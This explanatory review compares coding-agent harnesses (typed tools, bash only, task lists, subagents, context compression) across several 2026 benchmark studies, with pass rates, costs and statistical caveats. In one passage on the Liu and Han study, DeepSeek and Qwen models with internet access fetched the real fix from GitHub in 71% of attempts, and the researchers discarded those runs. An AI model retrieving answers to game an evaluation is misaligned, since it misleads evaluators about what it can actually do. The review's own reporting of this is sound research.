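With typed tools, the 30B model solved 75 more tasks on SWE-bench Verified and nine more on Terminal-Bench than with bash alone. The 120B model solved only eight and four more. The 550B model solved 18 more SWE-bench tasks and five more Terminal-Bench tasks with bash alone, and its cost fell by 53% on SWE-bench and 30% on Terminal-Bench. Mistral-Medium-3.5 solved 116 more SWE-bench tasks with typed tools than with bash alone, but six fewer Terminal-Bench tasks.

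The test had little chance of detecting the smaller differences on Terminal-Bench. The 550B model's lead there is five tasks. Even if those were the only tasks whose outcome differed, $p$ would be $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 0.06, which is not significant. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the direction of the results across models and benchmarks.

A low cost per task can also mean that the agent stopped early, which is mostly why the 30B model's bash-only attempts were cheap. Cost per solved task is a better guide. On SWE-bench, it fell from about $3.54 with typed tools to $1.60 with bash alone for the 550B model, and from about $4.58 to $3.79 for Mistral, although Mistral left 116 more issues unfixed with bash alone.

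### Calls to tools that no longer existed

The 30B model kept calling its typed tools even when they were switched off. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only attempts ended after a call to a tool the harness no longer offered, and the average attempt fell from 71 steps to 15. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model was repeating patterns of tool use from its training instead of working out the equivalent shell commands.

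The same model's SWE-bench attempts also ended too soon. With bash alone, 75.4% finished without an edit to the project's code, compared with 27.8% with typed tools. Among the attempts that made an edit, about 41% succeeded with bash alone and 35% with typed tools. The bash-only group probably contains easier tasks, so its higher success rate isn't evidence that bash produced better edits. The typed tools seem to have helped mainly by keeping the model working long enough to make an edit.

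Lack of practice with bash can't fully explain these failures, because the 30B model had seen bash-only work in training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the model, lists training trajectories from mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and SWE-agent, as well as terminal tasks in two versions of Terminus. However, mini-SWE-agent originally read its commands from plain text. If the model learned bash mostly in that form and learned formal tool calls from harnesses with more tools, it might use the wrong tool names whenever it had to make a formal call. That would be a narrower weakness than being unable to write shell commands.

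The size of the effect also depends on how a harness handles a call to a missing tool. Fan and colleagues' harness normally returns tool errors as text so the model can correct itself. They did not test whether a message such as "this tool is unavailable, use bash" would have helped the model recover in these attempts. If it had, the 30B model might have needed far less than a full set of typed tools.

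### Fewer, larger steps

With bash alone, the 550B model did more in each step. It made 32% fewer tool calls on SWE-bench Verified and 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, the median attempt fell from 47 actions to 31, and the share of actions that wrote code rose from 16% to 27%.

On SWE-bench, the model's largest edit in a typical attempt also grew from 18 lines to 54, and the number of times it returned to a file it had already edited fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per task. Its cost fell proportionally more than its number of calls, as expected when the harness resends the history at every step.

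All four models went back to files less often with bash alone, but only the 550B model made clearly larger edits. The 30B model's typical largest edit halved, from 26 lines to 13, and the 120B model's barely changed. Mistral's edits were already large with typed tools and became somewhat smaller. Bash lets an agent combine several operations, but in this study only the largest model combined them well enough to improve both its pass rate and its cost on both benchmarks.

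### Mistral's reversal

Mistral-Medium-3.5 is hard to classify as good or bad at using a shell. On Terminal-Bench, it did 71.9% of its work through bash even when it had typed tools, and removing those tools did no apparent harm. On SWE-bench, it did only 40.4% of its work through bash and made 31.4 typed calls per task, compared with 13.1 on Terminal-Bench. Fan and colleagues conclude that the best interface depends on the type of task as well as the model. Terminal-Bench tasks suit a command line, while SWE-bench tasks require the agent to find its way around a large codebase.

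To find out where attempts went wrong, the study used GPT-5.5 to label the purpose of each step and, for failed SWE-bench attempts, the earliest stage that failed. Three people checked the labels for 200 attempts and agreed with about 94% of them, but only 50 of the checked labels were for the stage of failure.

Most of the extra failures Mistral had with bash alone occurred before it tried to fix anything. The share of its SWE-bench attempts that ended without an edit rose from 1.2% with typed tools to 32.8% with bash alone. The share of failed attempts that never reached the right file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. Total failures rose from 157 to 273, so failures to reach the right file account for about 88 of the 116 extra failures.

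Mistral's median attempt lasted 47 steps with bash alone and 53 with typed tools, whereas the 30B model often stopped almost immediately. The labels show where the attempts failed, but they don't explain why a model that handled a shell well on Terminal-Bench could not use one to find the right file. Training may be part of the reason, since Mistral AI says it built the model to call multiple tools reliably. A model that learned to explore code with dedicated search and reading tools could depend on them for that task and still write good shell commands for other work.

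### The task list

The task list is the `update_plan` tool. The harness instructs the model to write a plan before doing anything else on any task of about three or more steps, and repeats this in reminders until a plan exists. Each item has a description and a status (pending, in progress or completed). The model must send the complete list whenever it changes anything, and is supposed to keep exactly one item in progress. The harness shows the current list before every step but doesn't add old copies to the history. Switching the task list off removes the tool, the instructions and the reminders.

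All the runs in the next table use typed tools. As before, an asterisk marks a significant difference, and a positive difference favours the task list.

| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate, no list | Pass rate, list | Difference (points) | Cost, no list | Cost, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | +11.6* | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | −2.6 | $0.25 | $0.34 |
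| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | −2.0 | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | −0.4 | $4.65 | $3.14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 30B | 9.0% | 13.5% | +4.5 | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 28.1% | 0.0 | $0.38 | $0.28 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 550B | 46.1% | 44.9% | −1.1 | $2.52 | $2.43 |
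| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 39.3% | 37.1% | −2.2 | $3.71 | $2.22 |

The task list nearly doubled the 30B model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified. Without it, the median attempt lasted five steps, and 68.6% of attempts ended without an edit. Most of those never got beyond looking for the bug. With the list, the median attempt lasted 40 steps, and the share without an edit fell to 27.8%. The extra work raised the cost per task from 2 cents to 9.

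As with typed tools, the task list helped because more attempts reached an edit. Of the attempts that reached one, about 43% succeeded without the list and 35% with it. More attempts probably got there because an agent's run usually ends when the model sends a message with no tool call, and a list of unfinished items before every step makes the model less likely to stop too early. Fan and colleagues did not compare the list with a plain reminder to keep working, so the plan itself may contribute less than the repeated prompt.

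The 120B model gained nothing from the list. On SWE-bench with the list on, it solved 13 fewer tasks at 36% higher cost, and the share of attempts that ended without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%. Some of that rise may be chance, because the share ranged from 16.6% to 24.4% across five ways of managing the history, all with the list on. The list kept the 30B model working, but there is no sign that it did the same for this one. On Terminal-Bench, the 120B model solved 25 tasks both with and without the list.

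For the two strongest models, the list mainly reduced cost. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut the 550B model's cost by 30% and Mistral's by 32%. The median attempt fell from 108 steps to 74 for the 550B model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. Most of the steps it removed were checks after an edit, while the search for the bug and the repair changed little. Being able to mark the last item as completed seems to help a model stop.

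Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant, and the pass rates largely support that. With the list, the 550B model solved 10 fewer tasks and Mistral solved two fewer, but neither drop is significant. Failures at the checking stage didn't clearly become more common either. With the list, their share of all failures fell from 8.1% to 7.0% for the 550B model and rose from 5.9% to 7.1% for Mistral. But a benchmark's tests can't catch every side effect of a change, so some of those checks might be worthwhile in real work.

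The savings on Terminal-Bench are less certain. Mistral's cost fell by 40%, from $3.71 to $2.22, but the $2.22 run looks unusually cheap. Runs with the list on and other ways of shortening the history cost between $3.65 and $4.16. The comparison with bash alone also uses the $2.22 run as its baseline, so bash appears more expensive at $2.75 per task, but it would look cheaper next to any of those other runs.

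### Single runs and small differences

Each version ran only once, so small differences in pass rate need particular caution. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. The pass rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. Its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even with random sampling turned off.

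If that figure also applies here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of at least $1.5 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.1 points. The 30B model's gains on SWE-bench, from tools and from the list, and Mistral's loss without typed tools are far too large for chance to explain. The 550B model's 3.6-point gain with bash alone is about 1.7 standard deviations, and chance would produce a difference that large roughly one time in eleven. However, the gain is significant in the paired test, and bash alone also gave the 550B model its highest pass rate on each benchmark among the 22 settings Fan and colleagues tried. It is reasonable to conclude that removing typed tools did not harm the model, but it is less clear whether it helped.

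The small losses with the task list are even harder to tell from zero. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point change on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point change about 36. The savings on SWE-bench are much more certain. With the list on, the 550B model cost $2.33 to $2.64 per task under four ways of shortening the history, compared with $3.31 without the list.

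### What else changed with the tools

In the tools condition, the harness also tracks which files the agent has read. After the agent edits a Python file with a typed tool, the harness automatically checks for syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports. It reports any problems but, unlike SWE-agent, doesn't reverse the edit. Changes made through bash get neither the checks nor the tracking, and the bash-only instructions tell the model to read a file back after changing it. Fan and colleagues therefore present their result as the effect of the complete interface rather than of the tools alone.

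The automatic checks probably explain little of the difference on SWE-bench for the 30B model and Mistral. These checks only help after an edit, and most of the additional failures with bash alone happened before any edit. Access to familiar tools for reading and searching is a better explanation, although the different instructions could also have contributed.

For the 550B model, the harness's rules and instructions may make typed tools look more expensive than they need to be. The agent must read a whole file before editing any part of it, and must read it again before editing if bash has changed it. The instructions also steer the model towards small edits and away from using bash for reading and searching. Some of the 53% saving with bash alone could come from dropping these rules and instructions. A tool that let the agent read 50 lines and then edit them might cost considerably less.

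### Size, training and strength

Fan and colleagues warn that size is an imperfect measure of capability, and Mistral is an example. It has slightly more parameters than the 120B model but solved far more SWE-bench tasks, and with typed tools it beat the 550B model on that benchmark. It also lost the most from switching to bash. Among these four models, then, strength on SWE-bench doesn't predict which ones need typed tools.

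Parameter counts aren't directly comparable between the two families either. The Nemotron models use only part of their parameters at a time, about 3 billion in the 30B model and 55 billion in the 550B model. Mistral-Medium-3.5 is a dense model, as Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* explains, so it uses all 128 billion, more than any of the other three models.

Even within the Nemotron family, the models differ in training as well as size. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained the 550B model on each kind of task in at least two harnesses to make it less dependent on any one harness. The model also learned from specialist models for software engineering and terminal use. This training may explain the 550B model's ease with bash as much as its size does. Results for a newer 120B model support this explanation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the newer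 model scores 71.1% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 550B model's 73.9%, and 60.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, above the 550B model's 54.8%.

The developers' scores suggest that this harness didn't suit the smaller models very well. NVIDIA measured the 30B model at 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified and the 120B model at 60.5%, both in OpenHands. In Fan and colleagues' harness they reached 25.2% and 44.0%, even with typed tools. The gap is smaller for the 550B model, which NVIDIA measured at 70.7%, and for Mistral, whose developer reports 77.6%. Settings other than the tools could contribute to these gaps. For example, Mistral AI recommends some random sampling when its model reasons before answering, but these runs used none.

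The choice of harness can also affect scores more than typed tools do. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports scores for the 120B model of 60.5% in OpenHands, 59.2% in OpenCode and 53.7% in Codex, a range of 6.8 points. Removing typed tools from Fan and colleagues' harness changed its pass rate by only 1.6 points.

None of the four models is close to the current best. The highest score in this study was 50.6%, while GPT-6 Astra led Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 ranking in September 2026 with 87.4%. Another ablation, *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026), offers some evidence about commercial agents. It compared the default tools in Claude Code and Codex with two restricted versions, on 100 SWE-bench tasks and a set of computation tasks. One version removed the editing tools but kept bash and some ways of reading files. The other offered a single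 tool that runs Python and shell code.

Pass rates differed by less than 3 points between the versions, but the effect on cost varied by agent and task. On the SWE-bench tasks, replacing the default tools with the single code tool cut Codex's cost by 19.9%. Claude Code's cost rose by 14.4%, though the increase was not statistically significant and came mainly from tasks it failed at least some of the time.

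## Ten models on three kinds of software task

Fan and colleagues' ablation covered four models on issue repair and command-line work. In *Beyond the Model*, also published in September 2026, Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on a wider range of tasks. They ran the models in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only bash, and in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with typed tools and a much more elaborate harness. OpenCode gave the strongest models little advantage on issue repair. On tasks that involved building or using a whole repository (all the files in a software project), only the strongest models benefited from it consistently. The researchers then added parts of a richer harness to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, and typed file tools were among the parts that raised scores.

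### How the comparison worked

Five of the models are from Alibaba's Qwen family (Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.7-Max) and five are from DeepSeek (DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Hu and colleagues ranked the models within each family by their scores on a coding index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In both families, the newer models rank higher. The researchers ran each model in both harnesses on three benchmarks.

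| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks used | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairs a reported issue | 300 of 731 | 250 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilds a program from scratch | 70 of 200 | 300 |
| GitTaskBench | Uses an existing repository to do a job | 54 of 54 | 250 |

The researchers drew random samples of tasks from the two larger benchmarks and gave every model the same tasks in both harnesses. They turned off the models' random sampling and extended reasoning. They report no reruns or significance tests, so small differences could be due to chance.

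Like the comparisons of SWE-agent with mini-SWE-agent, this one measures complete harnesses, so it can't show how much the typed tools contribute.

### Issue repair

On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent narrowed from about 6 points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max. Among the DeepSeek models, those in the middle of the range gained most from OpenCode. DeepSeek-R1 gained little, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved two more tasks in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, scoring 34.3% and 33.7%.

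The shrinking lead among Qwen models is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two harnesses disagreed on one task in ten for each model, chance alone would give each lead a standard deviation of about 5.5 tasks. The 10-task change between the weakest and strongest models would then be only about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the difference between two leads. More disagreement would make the change even less convincing. However, the lead shrank gradually over five models rather than in one jump, which somewhat strengthens the evidence.

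The Qwen team's tests also support the peak in the middle of the DeepSeek range. SWE-agent's largest lead over mini-SWE-agent in those tests was 13.6 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 on SWE-bench Pro.

OpenCode barely changed the pass rate, but it affected the running costs of the two strongest models differently, making Qwen3.7-Max more expensive and probably making DeepSeek-V4-Pro cheaper. Qwen3.7-Max solved eight more tasks in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent but processed about twice as much prompt text per task, 1.52 million tokens instead of 0.77 million. DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed 37% less text in OpenCode and took about half as many steps, 32 instead of 62. It made slightly more tool calls in total, but OpenCode let it make several in one step, which meant resending the history less often.

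### Gains on a benchmark with little room left

Hu and colleagues also compare harnesses using SWE-bench Verified leaderboard scores. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4.07 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4. They take this as further evidence that better models benefit less from a complex harness.

But a gain in percentage points also depends on how many tasks the baseline leaves unsolved. With bash alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 47.2% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 35.1%. A harness that rescued one in five of those failures would gain 9.4 points with the older model and 7.0 with the newer one, although it would be equally useful to both. One way to correct for this is to calculate the share of the baseline's failures that the richer harness recovers,

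$$r = \frac{h - m}{100 - m},$$

where $m$ is the pass rate in mini-SWE-agent and $h$ is the pass rate in the other harness. This is a net figure, since the richer harness may also fail some tasks that bash alone solved.

| Harness | Model | Pass rate, mini-SWE-agent | Gain (points) | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.60 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 4.07 | 12% |
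| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.60 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 5.47 | 16% |
| "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.40 | 22% |
| "Tools" | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 7.47 | 21% |
| "Tools" | Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 5.60 | 17% |

The share of failures that SWE-agent recovers still falls clearly, from 20% to 12%. The "Tools" harness recovered almost the same share with both Sonnet models, so its contribution fell from 10.40 points to 7.47 almost entirely because there were fewer failures to recover. With Claude Opus 4 the share drops to 17%, but one leaderboard entry is weak evidence of a trend.

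The OpenHands decline has another explanation. The full leaderboard includes systems that make several attempts at each task. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) reports that OpenHands solved 60.6% of the tasks with one attempt each and 66.4% when a separately trained model picked the best of five attempts. The 13.60-point gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet implies a score of exactly 66.4%, so it almost certainly comes partly from the four extra attempts. With a single attempt, the gain would be 7.8 points, or 17% of failures. If the Claude Sonnet 4 entry also used one attempt, that share barely changed between the two models.

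Even the label "Tools" is uncertain, because *From Question Answering to Task Completion* attributes the same scores to a different harness, SWE-agent.

The calculation also assumes that every task is solvable. If models of that time could not solve the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged badly flawed, the practical limit would be 83.6%. The "Tools" share would then rise from 34% to 40% between the two Sonnet models, while SWE-agent's would fall from 31% to 22%. The leaderboard therefore does not consistently show whether stronger models benefit less. Claude Opus 5 now solves 97% of SWE-bench Verified with bash alone, so a harness could add at most 3 points to its score, however useful it might be elsewhere.

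OpenCode barely raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate on the issue-repair tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and a ceiling can't explain why. The model failed about two thirds of the tasks with bash alone, and OpenCode recovered a net 1% of those failures. Even if about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, more than a third of all tasks would remain for a better harness to solve.

### Building and using whole repositories

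*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets much larger tasks than repairing an issue. The agent gets a working program and its documentation, but no source code. It can run the program, but it can't read the program file or go online. It must write source code, in any language, for a program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests run the new program on many inputs and compare its behaviour with the original's. The 200 programs range from small command-line utilities to the PHP interpreter and the video software FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and 770 tests.

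OpenCode did not help the weaker models more than the stronger ones on this benchmark. Only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with it. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and with DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models. GitTaskBench has only 54 tasks, so each is worth 1.9 percentage points, and it is uncertain exactly which model in each family was the first to benefit.

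Hu and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between the tasks. Issue repair follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions. Building a program can take tens of thousands of lines, and GitTaskBench requires the agent to work out its own procedure. They also suggest that training on SWE-bench-style tasks has made a helpful harness less necessary for issue repair. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

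The scoring may contribute too. SWE-bench Pro gives credit only for a complete fix. The ProgramBench scores appear to be the average share of tests passed, so a harness that helps a model get slightly further raises the score even if the program remains unfinished. Yang, Lieret and colleagues warn that this measure is useful only for relative comparisons, because a single failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw. When they introduced the benchmark in May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. Programs that pass more tests may therefore still be unusable.

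The step limit could also favour OpenCode, because an agent that makes several tool calls per step can do more before it must stop. On SWE-bench Pro, agents made about one tool call per step in mini-SWE-agent, while Qwen3.7-Max made nearly two in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues cut ProgramBench's limit from 1,000 steps to 300 to save money. Under the original limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 model calls per task. The effect is probably modest, since the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models averaged 104 and 142 steps in mini-SWE-agent, but some runs did reach the limit.

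Research outside software also suggests that strong models can gain from a richer harness when the work is hard. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. The study registered in advance a prediction that better models would be less sensitive to the harness. According to a summary by Wang and Huang (2026) in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, the most capable model instead gained the most at the harder level.

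### Adding one component at a time

Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent with optional components, to find out which parts of a complex harness matter. They tested each component separately with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The baseline scores were 42.88 and 45.14, respectively. The table shows changes relative to mini-SWE-agent in score, measured in points, and in prompt text, the total amount the model processed per task.

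| Component added | Score, Qwen | Score, DeepSeek | Prompt text, Qwen | Prompt text, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
| Task list | small gain | small gain | +21% | +4% |
| Skills | gain | larger gain | +13% | +3% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% | +52% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
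| All components | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

The typed tools read, write and edit files, and find files whose names match a pattern. The agent also keeps bash. The typed tools helped here, whereas Fan and colleagues found that the largest Nemotron model did slightly better without them. The type of work may explain the difference. An agent building a program has to create many long files, and a writing tool accepts the contents directly, while in bash the agent has to put them inside a command without making a quoting mistake. If the baseline was version 1 of mini-SWE-agent, which did not use formal tool calls, some of the gain could also come from NanoHarness's use of them.

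A subagent is a separate run of the model that starts with an empty history, has a restricted set of tools and returns a report to the main agent. One task-specific subagent studies how the original program behaves, another runs the original and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results, and a third reviews the submission. The general subagents have broader roles, such as analysing requirements, designing the architecture or generating code. With the general subagents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 83% more tool calls and processed 52% more text, but its score fell. Delegation helped only when the harness's designers had already identified which tasks were worth delegating.

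The subagents that helped were designed for this benchmark's kind of task. Comparing two programs on the same inputs is close to what the hidden tests do, so the subagents' gains may not carry over to work where the agent has no finished program to compare against. Each subagent can also run for up to 50 rounds, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work.

The task list works much like the one in Fan and colleagues' harness. It helped both models slightly but didn't bring the savings that Fan and colleagues saw with their two strongest models. Qwen3.7-Max took about as many steps as before but processed 21% more text.

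Skills are written instructions for particular jobs, such as diagnosing a failed build or generating unusual inputs for a command-line program. The agent sees only a short catalogue until it requests the full text of a skill. This saves space in the prompt but depends on the model recognising when a skill would help.

Context compression greatly reduced costs but lowered both scores. It saves very long outputs to a file and shows the agent only a short preview. If the history still grows too long, it trims old results and, as a last resort, has the model summarise them. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to missing details, since an agent rebuilding a program needs to remember many small facts about the program's behaviour. Agents with compression also stopped much sooner. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average run fell from 142 steps to 54.

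The previews or the earlier trimming probably did more harm than the summaries, because a typical run would never have approached the compression budget. That budget was 350,000 tokens, while the average prompt without compression was about 38,000 tokens for Qwen3.7-Max and 71,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Compression seems worthwhile when an agent would otherwise run out of space, as in Fan and colleagues' runs with a small context window, and risky when it wouldn't.

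With every component switched on, NanoHarness scored 50.25 with Qwen3.7-Max and 51.35 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both scores were within 1.5 points of OpenCode's and about 2 points or less below Claude Code's. Task-specific subagents alone produced 80% of the full harness's gain for Qwen3.7-Max and 72% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The separate gains from typed tools and these subagents add up to more than the full harness's gain, so they must overlap or other components must cancel part of them. Hu and colleagues did not remove components from the full version one by one, so NanoHarness might score higher without compression or general subagents.

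### Too many probes or too few

The gains seem to come mainly from a change in how agents probed the original program, that is, how they ran it on chosen inputs to see what it does. The researchers read through poor runs in mini-SWE-agent and found two common mistakes. Some agents tested one small detail after another without covering the program's main functions, then used up their budget and finished in a hurry. Others ran a few probes, assumed they understood the program and checked their own version only superficially.

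Two attempts to rebuild `jq`, a tool for extracting and transforming structured data, show the effect of excessive probing. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent probed the original 133 times, and its program passed 1,602 of 6,491 tests (24.7%). In NanoHarness, it probed only 43 times, and its program passed 4,425 tests (68.2%). NanoHarness allowed more probes, but it gave the agent a separate process for studying behaviour and reporting the findings, and another for comparing the two programs, so more of the effort went into finding differences that mattered.

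For `calcurse`, a calendar that runs in a terminal, NanoHarness instead increased the number of probes. The agent probed the original only three times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 61.7% of the tests. In NanoHarness it probed 45 times and passed 75.2%. Agents therefore probed both programs nearly the same number of times in NanoHarness, although in mini-SWE-agent they had probed one far too often and the other far too little.

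The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the mechanism, and a single pair of runs can differ for many reasons. The wider data for Qwen3.7-Max support the explanation. Task-specific subagents, the most effective component, made both extremes less common. The complete NanoHarness also shifted the whole distribution towards more probes, so the large reduction for `jq` was not typical.

### Too weak for a complex harness

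The results for DeepSeek-R1 and for the weaker models on ProgramBench suggest that a model can be too weak to use a complex harness. More tools and procedures give it more opportunities, but also more instructions to follow and more decisions to make. Hu and colleagues propose a threshold of capability below which a model can't make use of them. On issue repair, the strongest models would also gain little because they do well without them, so models of intermediate strength would benefit most.

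DeepSeek-R1 is a poor test of this idea because it may have lacked training in the format OpenCode requires, rather than the ability to repair code. It averaged only 9 steps per task in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode relies on function calling, the formal way to request a tool. The study used the original release of DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek lists support for function calling among the improvements in a later update. Missing training is a less likely explanation for the weaker models' results on ProgramBench, because several of them did benefit from OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro.

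Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, also found that gains peaked for mid-strength models, with a different kind of harness improvement. They had models write new skills based on earlier attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, then measured how much an agent gained from the best set. The weak model Qwen3-32B started at 3.6% and gained 4.4 points. Qwen3-235B started at 20.7% and gained 19.3, while Claude Opus 4.6 started at 74.2% and gained 2.6. As shares of the tasks each model had failed, the gains are 5%, 24% and 10%. Opus 4.6 therefore gained little partly because it had fewer failed tasks left to solve, but that doesn't explain the small gain for Qwen3-32B, which had failed almost all of them.

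On another benchmark designed around skills, Lin and colleagues found that the weak model, Qwen3-32B, loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs. A judging model found that it followed the skill's instructions in 14% of those. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded a skill in 96% of its runs and was judged to have followed the instructions in 76% of those. In one run, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the loading request inside a larger action, so the harness didn't recognise it. In another, it loaded the skill, tried the first approach and gave up when that failed, although the instructions described alternatives.

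A harness that relies on the model's own judgment can make a weak model worse. *Harness-Zero* (2026) describes a design in which a second copy of the model reviews each step and can replace it. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 point higher with this design than with an automatically optimised conventional harness, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 4 points higher, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest of the four models tested, scored 12 points lower. As the reviewer, Qwen replaced 66% of the steps it saw, and its changes did more harm than good.

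How much structure the instructions have matters too. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) varied only the instructions, from two lines to a strict six-stage procedure. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters solved none of 24 simple file tasks with the shortest instructions, 58.3% with moderate ones and 4.2% with the strictest. A Gemma model of similar size solved 91.7% with all three. These figures are rough because there were few tasks and each was run once, but the gap between the two models is large enough to take seriously.

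Very small models can also do better in OpenCode than with bash alone. Wang and Huang ran four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters on 18 tasks that required producing files, and scored each task from 0 to 1, with partial credit. OpenCode scored higher than mini-SWE-agent for three of the four models, with 0.63 against 0.15 for the largest. The small models often couldn't produce replies in the form mini-SWE-agent required. The exception was a 3.7-billion-parameter model from a different family, which scored 0.28 in mini-SWE-agent and zero in OpenCode. Some of its OpenCode runs had produced usable files but hit the time limit, and counting those files raised its OpenCode score to 0.19.

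## Three coding products compared with reruns of themselves

Studies of harnesses usually run each model once in each harness, so some of the difference they report might also appear between two runs of the same harness. To measure how much, Liu and Han (2026, *What Does a Harness Buy?*) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. Switching harness changed the outcome of about as many tasks as a rerun did, and none of the three was consistently best. But one model did much worse in OpenCode than in the other two, and another did much better there than in mini-SWE-agent. The choice of harness changed the cost by less than 10% for some models and three- to fourfold for one.

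### How the comparison worked

Claude Code and OpenCode, unlike mini-SWE-agent, have typed file tools and long instructions, and they shorten the history automatically. Liu and Han kept most default settings because they wanted to know what a user would get. Their study, like the ten-model study, therefore can't isolate the effect of typed tools.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and were split into two sets. The hard set has the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour. The large set has 445 of the remaining tasks. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four also attempted the large set.

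In earlier runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that retrieved the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all of these results and cut off the agents' internet access.

### No consistent winner

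The table gives the number of hard tasks solved out of 45. Each number is one run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
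| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

A single run can be misleading. In the first run, HY4-Preview solved five more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a lead of 11 points. In the second, it solved 24 tasks in each of the three harnesses. Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points.

Estimates from the large set are more precise. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The intervals for single models are wider, but in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses they exclude a difference of more than 5 points. The other four comparisons are all between OpenCode and another harness on a Qwen model.

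Claude Opus 5.5 did not clearly do better in Claude Code than in other harnesses, even though Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code. On the 391 tasks from the large set that it completed in every harness, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code's lead is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it had no lead on the hard set.

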